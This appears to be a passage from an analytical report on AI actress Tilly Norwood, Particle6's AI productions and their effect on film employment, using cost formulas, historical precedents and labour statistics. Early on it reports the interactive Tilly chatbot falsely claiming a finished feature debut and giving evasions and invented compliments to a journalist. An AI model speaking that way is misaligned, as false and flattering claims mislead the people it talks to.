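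According to the headline of Alston's article, van der Velden said the switch was intentional. But her actual words were "I'm guessing she just wanted to show her language skills", and she would not have needed to guess if she had planned it. Bryant (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Stuns Piers Morgan After Glitching Mid-Interview*, treated the switch as a malfunction, which is the likelier explanation.

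The answer before the switch would matter more if it were true, because performers in a cast of digital replicas might earn licence fees but would not spend days on set. But the interactive Tilly is a poor source on its own film. KYMA's *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026) includes its statement that it had "already made" its feature debut in *Misaligned*, which was still in development two months later. In *ИИ-актриса Тилли Норвуд провалила интервью* ("AI actress Tilly Norwood flunked an interview"), the pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) described a journalist's unmoderated conversation with it that soon turned into evasions, invented compliments and chatbot errors. Particle6's statement that human actors will play an essential part is better evidence, though the company has yet to name one.

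These failures may also create work for people. A live conversation that goes wrong cannot be generated again, so clients who book the interactive Tilly may want someone on hand to step in. The filmed Tilly avoids this problem because an editor discards the bad clips.

### *Take the Lead* and a conventional shoot

*Take the Lead* shows Tilly on stage at a stadium concert, on talk shows and on an inflatable flamingo in the clouds. To film these scenes conventionally, a producer would probably hire a singer, actors to play the hosts and a few dozen extras, multiply the crowd digitally, and build or rent the sets. The shoot would also need camera, lighting and sound crews, make-up artists, drivers and caterers.

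Nobody has budgeted that version, so these numbers are invented. Suppose it had 60 people on set for two days, 33 of them performers, and needed another 40 person-days of preparation and editing. The total would be 160 person-days, including 66 for performers. Particle6's 18 people would match that total if they averaged about nine days each. The company hasn't published how long they spent, but nine days is plausible because van der Velden needed about a month for a two-minute sketch.

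The AI version may therefore have provided as much work as a conventional shoot. This supports van der Velden's argument that AI production employs people, and critics who imagine someone pressing a button are wrong about how Particle6 worked in 2026. However, the performers' share of the work falls from 66 days to the time van der Velden spent acting.

The table sets out what happens to each kind of work when a production is made entirely with AI.

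| Kind of work | What happens to it | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, directing, producing, design, editing | Remains, with different tools | Credits of *Take the Lead* |
| Prompting, creative technology, developing AI characters | New | Credits of *Take the Lead*; Krage's post |
| Playing the lead | Shrinks to performance capture, or disappears | Van der Velden as Tilly |
| Supporting and background acting | Disappears | *AI Commissioner* |
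| Singing and playing music | Disappears | Suno's song |
| Make-up, hair, making and fitting costumes | Disappears | Nobody to make up or dress |
| Camera, lighting and sound recording on set | Mostly disappears | Performance capture still needs some recording |
| Flights, catering, generators | Disappears | Van der Velden's list of what AI skips, in Priestley |

Some job titles remain while most of the work under them disappears. *Take the Lead* had a costume designer, but no one had to sew or alter the costumes, or clean them between takes. In a conventional wardrobe department, more people do those tasks than design, and many designers start out doing them. Particle6's entry-level placements replace some of those openings for people who want to work with AI.

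Hybrid productions keep much more of the human work. If real actors perform in front of AI-generated scenery, the production still needs make-up artists, camera crew and caterers, and the job losses fall mainly on set builders and location staff.

### Do the limits of July 2026 still hold?

When van der Velden spoke to Reuters in July 2026, Particle6's tools could generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time. A 90-minute film would need at least 180 clips, and each character would have to look and sound the same in all of them.

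The limit no longer holds for the best tools. gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) reported in October that Higgsfield, a video-generation service, had raised its maximum from about one minute to more than ten. Nine ten-minute clips would be enough for a feature. Other tools are still well short of 30 seconds. American Movie Company's *Google Expands Gemini Video Generation* puts the maximum for Google's Gemini Omni Flash at 15 seconds, up from the four to eight that had been usual. As of July, Particle6 had not disclosed which tools it would use for *Misaligned*, so it is unclear whether its limit has changed.

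Clip length probably mattered less than it seemed. *How the Chess With Death AI Short Was Made* (2026) counted about 55 shots in a 166-second AI film, or one every three seconds. A feature cut at that pace would have about 1,800 shots, and hardly any would come near the old 30-second limit. It is harder to keep the character, light and setting the same from shot to shot. Longer generation helps because one run of the software can produce a whole scene, whereas users who had to join separate clips by hand often got visible mismatches.

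Two weeks before the Higgsfield announcement, Seitz (2026) reported in *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* that people who make AI films for a living were still stressing how hard the work is. A ten-minute clip may not suit them very well, since one bad moment in the middle can mean regenerating the whole clip.

### Why today's labour may not protect tomorrow's jobs

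Much of the work at Particle6 exists because the software makes mistakes. Suppose each of a feature's 1,800 shots takes ten attempts, and each attempt takes someone five minutes to prompt and check. That is 1,500 hours, or about 40 weeks for one person. If better software needed only two attempts per shot, this work would fall by four-fifths, to 300 hours or about eight weeks, without making the film worse.

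The tools have already improved. In the summer of 2025 van der Velden said that consistency had been a problem only a few months earlier, and that she could now build characters directly from photographs. She also estimated that AI let her film a comedy in one day instead of three. On that estimate, the saving in labour is more than two-thirds, because a conventional filming day needs a whole cast and crew, while a day of prompting may need only her.

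Van der Velden told Webb that although one person can make a whole film on a laptop, "you still need a range of departments to create a premium product". But she also told Webb that people in China were starting to create scenes at the push of a button, and she told Priestley that she did not rule out whole films made that way.

Directors, writers and designers are the best protected as the software improves, because somebody still has to decide what the film should be. They may also use the time they save to attempt more difficult films, in which case the work per film would fall more slowly than the number of attempts per shot. Prompters and technologists are more exposed, since much of their job is getting usable results from an unreliable tool.

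The performer behind Tilly has the least secure job. Van der Velden uses performance capture because prompting does not reliably produce good acting. Once prompting does, a studio that wants to save money has little reason to pay someone to act the part, unless audiences care that a person did. The prompters could still keep their jobs if the studio made five films in the time one used to take and someone paid for the other four.

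## When cheaper production creates or removes jobs

The central question in the economics of AI production is whether someone would pay for those other four films. If buyers order the same number of films as before and keep the savings, four-fifths of the work disappears. Economic theory doesn't settle the argument, but it shows which numbers matter.

### Displacement, output and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks that firms divide between people and capital, which here means software and the computers that run it. Automation causes displacement by moving a task from people to capital, as when Suno generated the singing on *Take the Lead*.

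Automation also makes production cheaper, so customers may buy more of the product. This *productivity effect* creates work in the tasks that people still do. For example, if studios make more films, editors have more to edit. Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as developing an AI character's personality. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect* because it brings people back into production.

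In their model, automation always lowers labour's share of value added (the share of income from production that goes to workers), and it may reduce total demand for workers even while productivity rises. New tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for workers. When they applied the model to US industry data, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to automation displacing workers faster (especially in manufacturing), new tasks bringing fewer workers back in, and slower productivity growth. Film is a tiny part of that economy and may behave differently, but their finding is a reason not to assume that new tasks will appear as fast as old ones disappear.

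The strength of the productivity effect depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. For a small change, it is the percentage rise in purchases divided by the percentage fall in price. For a large one it is safer to use ratios:

new purchases ÷ old purchases = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 1, cutting the price to a tenth brings ten times as many purchases, so total spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases rise only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten), and total spending falls by more than two-thirds. This assumes that producers pass the saving on. If a studio keeps the saving as profit, its clients have no reason to order more.

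### What van der Velden has claimed about costs and output

The best-known figure for the saving comes from Particle6, which advertises "up to 90% cost reduction" from many small gains across the whole production process, in commercials, branded content and traditional television. Some press coverage has presented this as what a producer would save by using Tilly, but Particle6 doesn't mention AI performers or feature films in the statement. The figure is a maximum, and the company gives no example of a budget before and after.

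Van der Velden and her company have given several other figures. On her LinkedIn profile, quoted in TVovermind's *Meet Tilly Norwood*, she cites a "ten-fold" reduction in the cost of video production, or 90 per cent. Elsewhere on its website, Particle6 offers savings of up to 80 per cent. The Drop's *You Won't Need a Crew to Make a Hit Show* (2025), based on a podcast interview that April, put the reduction at 60 per cent across the studio's production work. By November she was telling The Ankler that AI could halve the budget and timeline of a traditional film or series by replacing establishing shots and animal shots. In March 2026 she told Priestley that AI was "about half the time, half the cost".

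These figures cover different kinds of work, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. The later, smaller ones are probably a better guide to drama, because a corporate video with one speaker is much easier to automate than a series with a cast. Van der Velden's own point that high-end drama takes a lot of human skill and time is also hard to reconcile with a 90 per cent saving.

The claim about output is much vaguer, because Screen Daily's headline about a threefold increase gives no date, country or unit of measurement. Production could mean titles, hours of video or money spent. Three times as much spending would probably mean many more jobs, but three times as many titles could mean fewer. Production usually means the amount the industry makes, so the calculations below use the number of titles.

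Consultants also think output could rise. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* describes a potential net increase in content supply and demand if AI follows the pattern of earlier production and distribution technologies. Frontier Economics' *AI set to shake up the screen content industry* predicts that some jobs will disappear and others will appear, and says total supply could grow. Neither forecast shows that employment will rise with supply.

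### Working out the number of jobs

A simple formula connects the two claims:

jobs = number of productions × cost per production × labour's share of cost ÷ average pay

Multiplying the first two terms gives total spending. Multiplying that by labour's share gives the wage bill, and dividing the wage bill by average annual pay gives the number of full-year jobs.

Suppose an industry makes 100 productions a year at £1 million each, half of the cost is labour, and average pay is £50,000. The wage bill is £50 million, which supports 1,000 jobs. With the company's largest saving and van der Velden's forecast, the industry would make 300 productions at £100,000 each. It would spend £30 million, including £15 million on wages, which would support 300 jobs at the same average pay. Output would have to rise tenfold to keep all 1,000 jobs.

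The answer improves quickly with smaller savings:

| Saving per production | Jobs left if output triples | Output needed to keep every job | Elasticity needed for output to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10 times | 0.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 5 times | 0.7 |
| 60% | 120% | 2.5 times | 1.2 |
| 50% | 150% | 2 times | 1.6 |
| 20% | 240% | 1.25 times | 4.9 |

If output triples, employment rises as long as the saving is less than two-thirds, so Van der Velden's modest figures support her jobs claim much better than the company's sales pitch does. But a smaller saving also gives buyers less reason to order more. At a saving of 20 per cent, output would triple only if demand were extremely sensitive to price.

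That low figure is plausible. George Strompolos, who runs the AI studio Promise, estimates in eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood's Traditional Production Model* that films combining human actors with AI could cost 20 to 50 per cent less. For one such film, the horror film *Touch Grass*, the crew used AI to generate a meadow around a real actor. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study that draws on interviews with visual-effects workers, contrasts the trade press's stories of rapid cost-cutting with the conditions in which studios adopt AI.

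McKinsey expects AI to affect about 20 per cent of spending on original content within five years. If AI cut the costs of that portion by the full 90 per cent and left other costs unchanged, average costs would fall by 18 per cent, and output would have to rise by about 22 per cent to preserve employment. Output would have to rise tenfold only if AI cut nearly all costs by 90 per cent.

At the other extreme, van der Velden told The Drop that one person would soon be able to make "a £50 million film in their bedroom", and that AI would let broadcasters approve more shows and create more jobs. With the labour share and pay used above, a conventional film on that budget provides 500 years of work. If one person could make its equivalent in a year, the industry would need 500 such films to replace those jobs. Both predictions can come true only if the number of films grows enormously or most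 producers choose not to work alone.

She also asked why anyone would refuse "10x output for 10% of the cost". If she meant ten times as many productions at a tenth of the cost each, total spending and employment stay the same. If she meant ten times the output for a tenth of the total cost, nine in ten jobs disappear.

### If labour's share or pay changes

AI production needs fewer flights, generators and sets, so wages could take up a larger share of the smaller budget. If labour's share rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the 300 cheap productions in this example would support 480 jobs instead of 300. Even if the whole budget went on wages, there would be 600 jobs, 40 per cent fewer than before the 90 per cent cost cut.

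Labour's share could just as easily fall. Software subscriptions and computing are capital costs, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model automation by itself pushes that share down. If it dropped to 25 per cent, only 150 jobs would remain. The direction depends on whether studios create enough new work for people, so the jobs van der Velden mentions, such as head of character, are important to her argument even though there are few of them.

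Lower average pay raises the job count in the formula. If average pay fell to £25,000, the 300 jobs would become 600, but workers as a group would earn no more than before. The average can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut. When a production replaces a star on £1 million with software, the average falls sharply and only one person loses work. Saving money on a few very expensive people eliminates fewer jobs than saving the same amount on the crew.

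### Extra productions and replacements

The calculation so far assumes that every production becomes cheap, but Van der Velden told The Ankler that AI is "additive" and that live action, animation and the AI genre will all grow. If she is right, the 100 conventional productions keep their 1,000 jobs and 200 extra AI productions at £100,000 each add 200 jobs, raising employment by 20 per cent.

The result depends on how many conventional productions AI replaces. In this example, a conventional production supports ten jobs and an AI production supports one, so each replacement loses nine jobs. The industry still gains jobs overall if AI replaces up to 22 of the 100 conventional productions, but loses jobs if it replaces 23 or more. Van der Velden could be right that most AI productions are new and still be wrong about jobs, because a few replacements can cancel out the jobs added by many new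 AI productions.

Buyers' behaviour so far is mixed. Tom Davidson, Particle6's chief commercial officer, told Broadcast International in July 2025 that buyers were asking many producers for the same quality with 25 per cent less money. If AI makes that possible and the buyer orders nothing extra, the formula gives 25 per cent fewer jobs. But some of those buyers may have less to spend, and might order nothing if the show weren't cheaper. Van der Velden described stalled films in this situation to Sky News.

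Jobs are more likely to survive at a broadcaster with a fixed annual budget. If it spends the whole budget whatever each programme costs, a 90 per cent saving per programme lets it make ten times as many, and employment can hold steady. But broadcasters have limited slots and viewers have limited time, so it may prefer to spend the savings on sports rights or return them to shareholders. That may create jobs elsewhere in the economy, which would help workers in general but wouldn't add jobs in Hollywood.

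Producers could also spend the saving on the same film. Van der Velden told The Ankler that cheaper establishing shots leave "more budget and time for the actor scenes". This is a good outcome for actors, but then the film's total budget doesn't fall by half, because the money saved on those shots goes to scenes with the cast.

### Why actors can lose when employment rises

Total employment can also rise while one occupation loses jobs. Suppose two of the ten jobs on each conventional production are for actors, and the AI productions employ none. The industry starts with 200 actors and 800 other workers. It then makes 200 extra AI productions and replaces 20 of the conventional ones with AI productions. Total employment rises by 2 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,020. Other jobs rise to 860, but acting jobs fall to 160, leaving one actor in five out of work.

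The formula works for a single occupation if labour's share of the cost is replaced by that occupation's share. Actors' share of a fully generated production is zero, so making ten or 1,000 of them creates no acting work. Performance capture and hybrid productions raise that share above zero, so the effect on actors depends on how Particle6 makes *Misaligned*. The Drop's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* (2026) reports plans to recruit directors, writers, editors and other crew, which fits the pattern of job gains outside acting.

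Background and voice actors are probably more at risk of being replaced by AI than stars. Stars help to sell a film, so replacing one may reduce the film's income as well as its cost, whereas few viewers choose a film for the people in the background. Charlie Fink, a veteran producer who writes about technology for Forbes, told Michigan Public that he expected "a ton of synthetic actors" but not in the most prestigious films.

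Van der Velden's advice to learn the tools makes sense because retraining can move a person from the losing group to the winning one. The advice works better for an editor, whose existing skills carry over, than for an actor who wants to keep acting.

### Photography and painting

History partly supports the comparison with photography that van der Velden made to Halliwell. According to Time's *How AI Will Make Art Worse* (2026), the French painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead in 1840 after first seeing a photograph. Painters instead entered a period of great experimentation with new styles.

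Photography also created a large new occupation. British censuses counted about 50 professional photographers in 1851 and about 2,500 ten years later. Much of their work was new, because many of their customers could never have afforded a painted portrait. This is the best historical support for the idea that cheap production can bring in buyers who were previously priced out.

Painters of portrait miniatures did badly, however. They sold small, fairly cheap likenesses, which photographers could supply for less. Some became photographers or coloured photographs by hand, and the trade dwindled. Painting survived as an art even though these painters lost their living, and the same could happen in acting.

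The comparison with painting also depends on buyers seeing a difference between the two products. A photograph is a poor substitute for a painting that looks nothing like one. Van der Velden has more recently presented AI film as a separate genre, which would give live action similar protection. But in April 2025 she had told The Drop, "If it's scripted, the audience should never know AI was involved." To the extent that studios achieve this, AI productions become direct substitutes for live action, and painting is a poor guide to the effect on jobs.

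### Theatre musicians after sound film

Sound film is the worst precedent for performers. In the silent era, cinemas hired musicians to accompany the pictures. *The Jazz Singer* popularised synchronised sound in 1927. According to the American Federation of Musicians, the US musicians' union, 22,000 theatre jobs disappeared within three years, while recording soundtracks created only a few hundred. The union had an interest in a high count, but even if its figure was much too high, the losses far exceeded the gains.

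Cinema musicians lost work even though demand for films was growing. Average weekly cinema attendance rose from 57 million in 1927 to 90 million in 1930, according to the US Census Bureau's historical series. Sound also created work for technicians, songwriters and actors with good speaking voices. None of this helped cinema violinists, because one studio orchestra could now accompany a film in every cinema in the country.

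AI performers resemble the soundtrack because once a studio has built a character, it can use it in many productions at once without hiring another person for each. The musicians' experience also shows that growing output does not protect people whose task is no longer needed.

But the position of film actors differs somewhat from that of cinema musicians. Musicians had jobs in every cinema, whereas a film actor's recorded performance already reaches every viewer, so an AI performer can replace at most the few people cast in each production. Audiences also often come specifically to see the actors, while the musicians were accompanists. Sound spread quickly because the public plainly wanted it, but demand for AI performers is still uncertain.

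### Animators after computer graphics

Computer animation gives van der Velden a better precedent. Disney needed about 800 people to make *The Lion King* (1994), which was mostly hand-drawn. Pixar made *Toy Story* (1995), the first fully computer-animated feature and a film of similar length, with about 110. Staff numbers don't measure how long each person worked, but animation employment didn't collapse, as those two films alone would have suggested it would.

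Much of the work for people who drew by hand disappeared. Disney's feature animation division shrank from about 2,200 people in 1999 to about 600 in 2004, and the company closed its Florida animation studio, which had employed about 250. Several of Disney's hand-drawn films had lost money, so computer graphics weren't the only cause.

Pixar grew to about 1,250 employees by 2024, even after its films had become more expensive. In the formula's terms, cost per production rose in the long run, from about $30 million for *Toy Story* to about $200 million for *Toy Story 4* (2019). Audiences paid for more detailed worlds and more convincing movement, and studios hired people to make them. If AI studios compete on quality in the same way, the 90 per cent saving may never materialise, and more jobs will survive.

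In a September 2025 statement quoted by TVovermind, Van der Velden made the related argument that computer-generated imagery had opened new possibilities "without taking away from live acting". This is largely true of leading roles. Andy Serkis performed Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, and computer artists built the creature around his work. The claim is less true of extras, because the same films used software to fill battlefields with soldiers, though no producer would have hired tens of thousands of people instead.

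The precedent is weaker for AI performers because computer animation automated drawing and left the acting to people. Animators still decided how Woody moved in *Toy Story*, and Tom Hanks voiced him. A video generator can produce both the movement and the voice, so a studio can make more ambitious films without hiring another performer.

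## Employment data from film and television

American film and television production lost about a third of its jobs between late 2022 and early 2026. Although AI video developed from a curiosity into a working tool over the same period, official figures show that most of the jobs were lost before software could produce a convincing performer.

### The fall since 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly payroll employment in US film and video production. Employment peaked at 289,100 jobs in October 2022 and had fallen 36 per cent, to 185,200, by February 2026. Single months are unreliable (the figure for January 2026 was 200,200), so the table uses yearly averages.

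The Los Angeles job figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees*, which also counts jobs in cinemas and sound recording. The last column comes from FilmLA, the non-profit that coordinates film permits in the area. FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* defines a shoot day as one crew's permission to film at one or more locations during any 24-hour period. The totals for the earlier years come from the Los Angeles Business Journal's *FilmLA* and FilmLA's *Season of Strikes Leaves LA Filming Near Lowest-Ever Levels*.

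| Year | US production jobs | Los Angeles film and sound jobs | Los Angeles shoot days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280,000 | 149,900 | 36,792 |
| 2023 | 228,000 | 109,800 | 24,873 |
| 2024 | 217,000 | 109,600 | 23,480 |
| 2025 | 193,000 | 101,100 | 19,694 |
| 2026 | 193,000 (January and February) | no annual figure yet | 14,003 (January to September) |
| Change, 2022 to 2025 | −31% | −33% | −46% |

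The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis series for California fell by 49,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025, and Los Angeles accounted for 48,800 of them. Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, reports that the county found a similar decline, with 36 per cent of jobs lost since 2022. The county also found that production of films for cinemas fell by 52 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

Filming in Los Angeles kept declining in 2026, though more slowly. Shoot days were 3.3 per cent lower than a year earlier in the first quarter (FilmLA, *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming*, 2026), 12.7 per cent lower in the second (FilmLA, *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production*, 2026) and 4.8 per cent lower in the third (*On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%*, 2026). Over the nine months, they fell 7 per cent.

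The latest national figure covers a wider category that includes cinemas and sound recording. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* lists 328,400 jobs in October 2026, slightly below July's 330,400. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* lists 426,900 jobs in the same category in May 2023. Employment has fallen by roughly 23 per cent since then, but the exact figure may change because the Bureau revises its past estimates.

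The unemployment rate among people who last worked in these industries jumped from 10.7 per cent in September to 19.3 per cent in October, even though the number of jobs rose that month. The unemployment rate comes from a household survey that includes few film workers, so the jump may be mostly sampling noise.

Payroll figures also leave out the self-employed. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Employment for Information* index includes many of them, and it fell by 16 per cent between 2022 and 2025 for the film and video industries as a whole. Payroll jobs in production and cinemas together fell by 21 per cent. Some people who lost staff jobs may have turned freelance, but the smaller fall isn't necessarily better news, because someone can be self-employed and have very little work.

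British figures matter too, because Particle6's jobs are in London. The British Film Institute put spending on film and high-end television production at about £4.2 billion in 2023 and £5.6 billion in 2024, most of it from abroad. Spending recovered in 2024, but when Bectu, the union for British film and television crew, surveyed more than 4,000 workers that February, it found 68 per cent out of work. In July the figure was still 52 per cent. People without work had more reason to answer, so Bectu's percentages are probably too high for the whole workforce, but they suggest that spending is not a reliable guide to employment.

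### Particle6 beside the industry totals

On the most favourable reading of its record, Particle6 added about 25 people. US production lost 103,900 jobs between the peak and February 2026, more than 4,000 for each person the studio added. The studio's vacancies that listed a location were in Britain, so few if any of its jobs would appear in the US figures.

A handful of similar studios in California would also be too small to show up in the national statistics. The Bureau's estimate of production jobs rose by 13,500 in January 2026 and fell by 15,000 in February. It would take 600 studios, each adding 25 people, to match the February fall.

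A comparison with conventional productions is fairer to a small company. GO-Biz, the California governor's office for business, reports that the state awarded tax credits to 170 projects in the year to June 2026, representing 34,921 cast and crew jobs. That is about 205 jobs per project, eight times the number Particle6 added. Most of those jobs last weeks or months, whereas some of Particle6's are permanent, so the difference in working time is much smaller than the difference in headcount.

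Critics also cannot attribute a noticeable part of Hollywood's decline to a company this small, whose AI performer had not starred in a feature film as of July 2026. Evidence that AI performers are reducing actors' work would have to come from the industry's wider use of the technology.

### When the jobs disappeared

The fall in employment can be divided into stages using the Bureau's monthly series. The writers' strike lasted from May to September 2023 and the actors' strike from July to November.

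| Period | Change in US production jobs | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | −55,700 | Streaming companies cutting back; no strike yet |
| January to April 2023 | +18,400 | Partial recovery |
| April to October 2023 | −47,700 | Strikes |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 | Return to work |
| February to November 2024 | −36,000 | No strike; fewer productions |
| November 2024 to February 2026 | −11,600 | Slow decline |

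The first stage equals more than half of the total fall. AI is very unlikely to have caused it, because ChatGPT came out midway through that stage, on 30 November 2022, and nobody was casting AI actors in films that winter. The drop was so abrupt that it may partly reflect how the Bureau adjusts and revises its estimates.

Google released Veo 3, the program that gave the characters in *AI Commissioner* their voices, in May 2025. By then, 92 per cent of the fall in production employment from its peak had already happened. Tilly first appeared two months later, and production employment has been nearly flat since. This timing rules out AI performers as the main reason Hollywood shrank, though earlier AI tools could have affected writing, concept art or visual effects before 2025.

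Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports an analysis that found the US has lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT. The headline attributes the whole loss to AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it. If that total includes film production, which lost about 100,000 jobs over the same period, then about half the loss was in an industry whose decline has several better explanations than AI.

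The trend does not support Van der Velden's optimism either. Employment has roughly stabilised since AI video became usable, but it would be just as wrong to credit AI with that. The industry may have finished cutting the productions it could no longer afford, or AI may be slowing a recovery that would otherwise have begun by now, and employment would look flat in either case.

### Strikes, streaming budgets and production abroad

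The Bureau of Labor Statistics names the strikes as a contributor to the decline in employment since 2023. The strikes explain the sharp fall that year and the rebound after it, but not the second decline in 2024, after they had ended.

Streaming companies probably explain more of that. They had ordered far more series than they could profitably show, and in 2022 investors began to demand profits. The television network FX, which used to publish an annual count, found 599 English-language scripted series in 2022 and 516 in 2023. The strikes caused part of that 14 per cent fall, but crews also lost the work that cancelled series would have provided the following year, so the effect lasted well after the strikes ended.

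Production also moved. According to a count cited by the California Assembly Budget Committee, 120 jurisdictions offered film and television incentives in 2024, and the number of programmes had risen by almost 40 per cent in seven years. The committee also cites an Otis College report that Los Angeles County's share of national film and television employment fell from 35 to 27 per cent in 2023. With national employment unchanged, that drop would have removed about 23 per cent of the county's jobs in the industry. Los Angeles lost 27 per cent that year, although the definitions differ slightly.

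The strikes must have caused some of that shift, because they hit union productions hardest and Los Angeles has more of those than most places. But the jobs didn't come back in 2024, as they should have if the strikes were the only cause. AI is a poor explanation for the change in share, because a producer in Atlanta or London can use the same software as one in Burbank.

The response to California's larger tax credit, which began in July 2025, is further evidence that productions relocate for financial incentives. Film and television projects with the credit accounted for 505 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles for its fourth season, and its showrunner says in *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* that the incentive made this possible. Los Angeles gained jobs that Canada lost, so the net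 gain for the industry was close to zero.

Relocation can't fully explain the 2026 decline either. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports the continued decline alongside lower production spending internationally. When total spending falls, a city can have less work even if its share grows.

Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the wider film and sound category show that output rose by 3.7 per cent in 2023 and fell by 1.4 per cent in 2024, while labour input fell by 14.8 and then 6.5 per cent. Over the two years, the industry produced about 2 per cent more with a fifth less labour. Automation could produce this pattern, but the 2023 strikes are a likelier explanation than AI, which few productions were using much that year. The biggest jump in output per hour, 21 per cent, also came in 2023, when cinemas and studios could keep earning from finished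 films while the people who make new ones were on strike.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

To separate the effect of AI from other changes in these years, economists score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, then compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations before and after the tools spread. If employment fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 10 per cent in the least exposed, the estimated effect of AI is the difference, five percentage points, because a recession that hurt both groups equally cancels out. The estimate is valid only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

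Three studies from the second half of 2026 reached different results. *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, Head Topics reported on a Statistics Canada study that found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a weak market for all young workers.

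Together, the three studies make it plausible that AI is closing some entry-level jobs, but unlikely that it has yet displaced large numbers of established workers. Losing entry-level jobs would matter in film, where people learn their trade in junior posts. But all three studies cover whole economies, and performers and crew barely show up in such data.

One reason is that actors are too few to affect a national average much: the Bureau counts 19,410 employed in the US film and sound industries in 2025. Another is how they are employed. In an earlier, 2025 version of their research, the Stanford economists used payroll records from ADP and kept only firms with data for every month of the period. That would exclude a company set up to make one film, as is usual in Hollywood. French actors and film technicians mostly work on a special type of short contract, so a fall in permanent hiring has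 little to do with them.

Even the Bureau's own film figures measure performers' employment imprecisely. Its monthly survey counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th, so the figures don't include an actor who works for two days near the end of the month. If those two days of work disappeared, the figures wouldn't change.

In film, exposure scores can miss jobs that are lost when AI replaces a whole scene. A make-up artist's job has low exposure because software can't apply make-up to a face. But when a producer generates a scene instead of shooting it, the make-up artist loses work along with the actor, the driver and the caterer. A study that used low-exposure film workers as its comparison group would find that employment had fallen in both groups and conclude that AI had little effect. To measure displacement in film, researchers would need to compare productions that AI can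 replace with those it can't, as well as comparing different kinds of job.

Research on freelancers more closely reflects how performers work. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied more than a million job posts on a large online freelancing platform between 2021 and 2023 for *Who Is AI Replacing?* (final version 2025). After image generators came out, posts for image-creation work fell by 17 per cent relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. Posts for writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate fell by 21 per cent after the release of ChatGPT.

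This is the best evidence that AI can quickly reduce demand for creative freelancers, and it comes from a comparison rather than a trend. But it has limited relevance to actors, because the platform's clients were often buying a logo or a product description and few cared who made it. The data also end almost two years before video generators could produce a talking character.

### Where AI already does screen work

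Direct evidence on AI performers is patchier. Producers have used AI performers or voices in advertising, dubbing, short dramas and crowd scenes, but the available numbers mostly cover single productions and usually come from the people who made those productions.

AI could most plausibly reduce work in commercials, because they are short, their budgets are large for their length and viewers rarely care who is in them. On-location shooting of commercials in Los Angeles fell by 15.9 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 562 shoot days, after falls of 21.5 per cent in the second quarter and 23.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. These FilmLA figures are consistent with advertisers replacing shoots with AI.

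The fall in commercial shoots could also be due to advertisers filming somewhere cheaper. Commercials can't get California's tax credit, and film and television shoots without the credit fell by a similar amount, 17 per cent, in the same quarter. Part of that 17 per cent fall is due to more projects now qualifying for the credit and so leaving the uncredited group. Even so, the fall in commercials is not clearly exceptional. FilmLA counts permits, and advertisers don't apply to it for one if they generate a commercial with AI or film it elsewhere, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

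The reported number of people needed to make an AI-generated commercial varies widely. In June 2025 the film-maker PJ Accetturo used Veo 3 to make a commercial for Kalshi, a prediction market, which ran during the NBA finals. Accetturo said the job took one person two or three days and cost about $2,000, with software generating everyone on screen. Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas commercial that year reportedly involved about 100 people, roughly as many as a conventional one. These two examples are anecdotal, but they fit the pattern of *Take the Lead*, an ambitious AI production that employed many people and almost no performers.

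Dubbing clearly illustrates how AI's effect on jobs depends on whether people would have been hired without it. In March 2025 Amazon began a trial of AI-aided dubbing on 12 licensed films and series, which it said would not otherwise have been dubbed. If so, no voice actor lost a part, and the staff who checked the results gained some work. Later that year Amazon put AI-generated English voices on several anime titles, including *Banana Fish*. Voice actors objected that a well-known series deserved a human cast, and Amazon withdrew the English dub. The technology was similar in both cases, but they differed in whether anyone believed that people would otherwise have been hired, and neither Amazon nor the actors could prove what would have happened.

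Short dramas are serials with episodes of a minute or two, made for vertical viewing on a phone. The format became popular in China, where studios have released some with fully AI-generated casts. Bona Film Group released an early example in 2024, a 12-part science-fiction series called *Sanxingdui: Future Apocalypse*. Its subject would have been expensive to film, so it is hard to say that the series took work from a live-action cast. A generated office romance would replace actors more directly, because producers can film that kind of story cheaply with a real cast.

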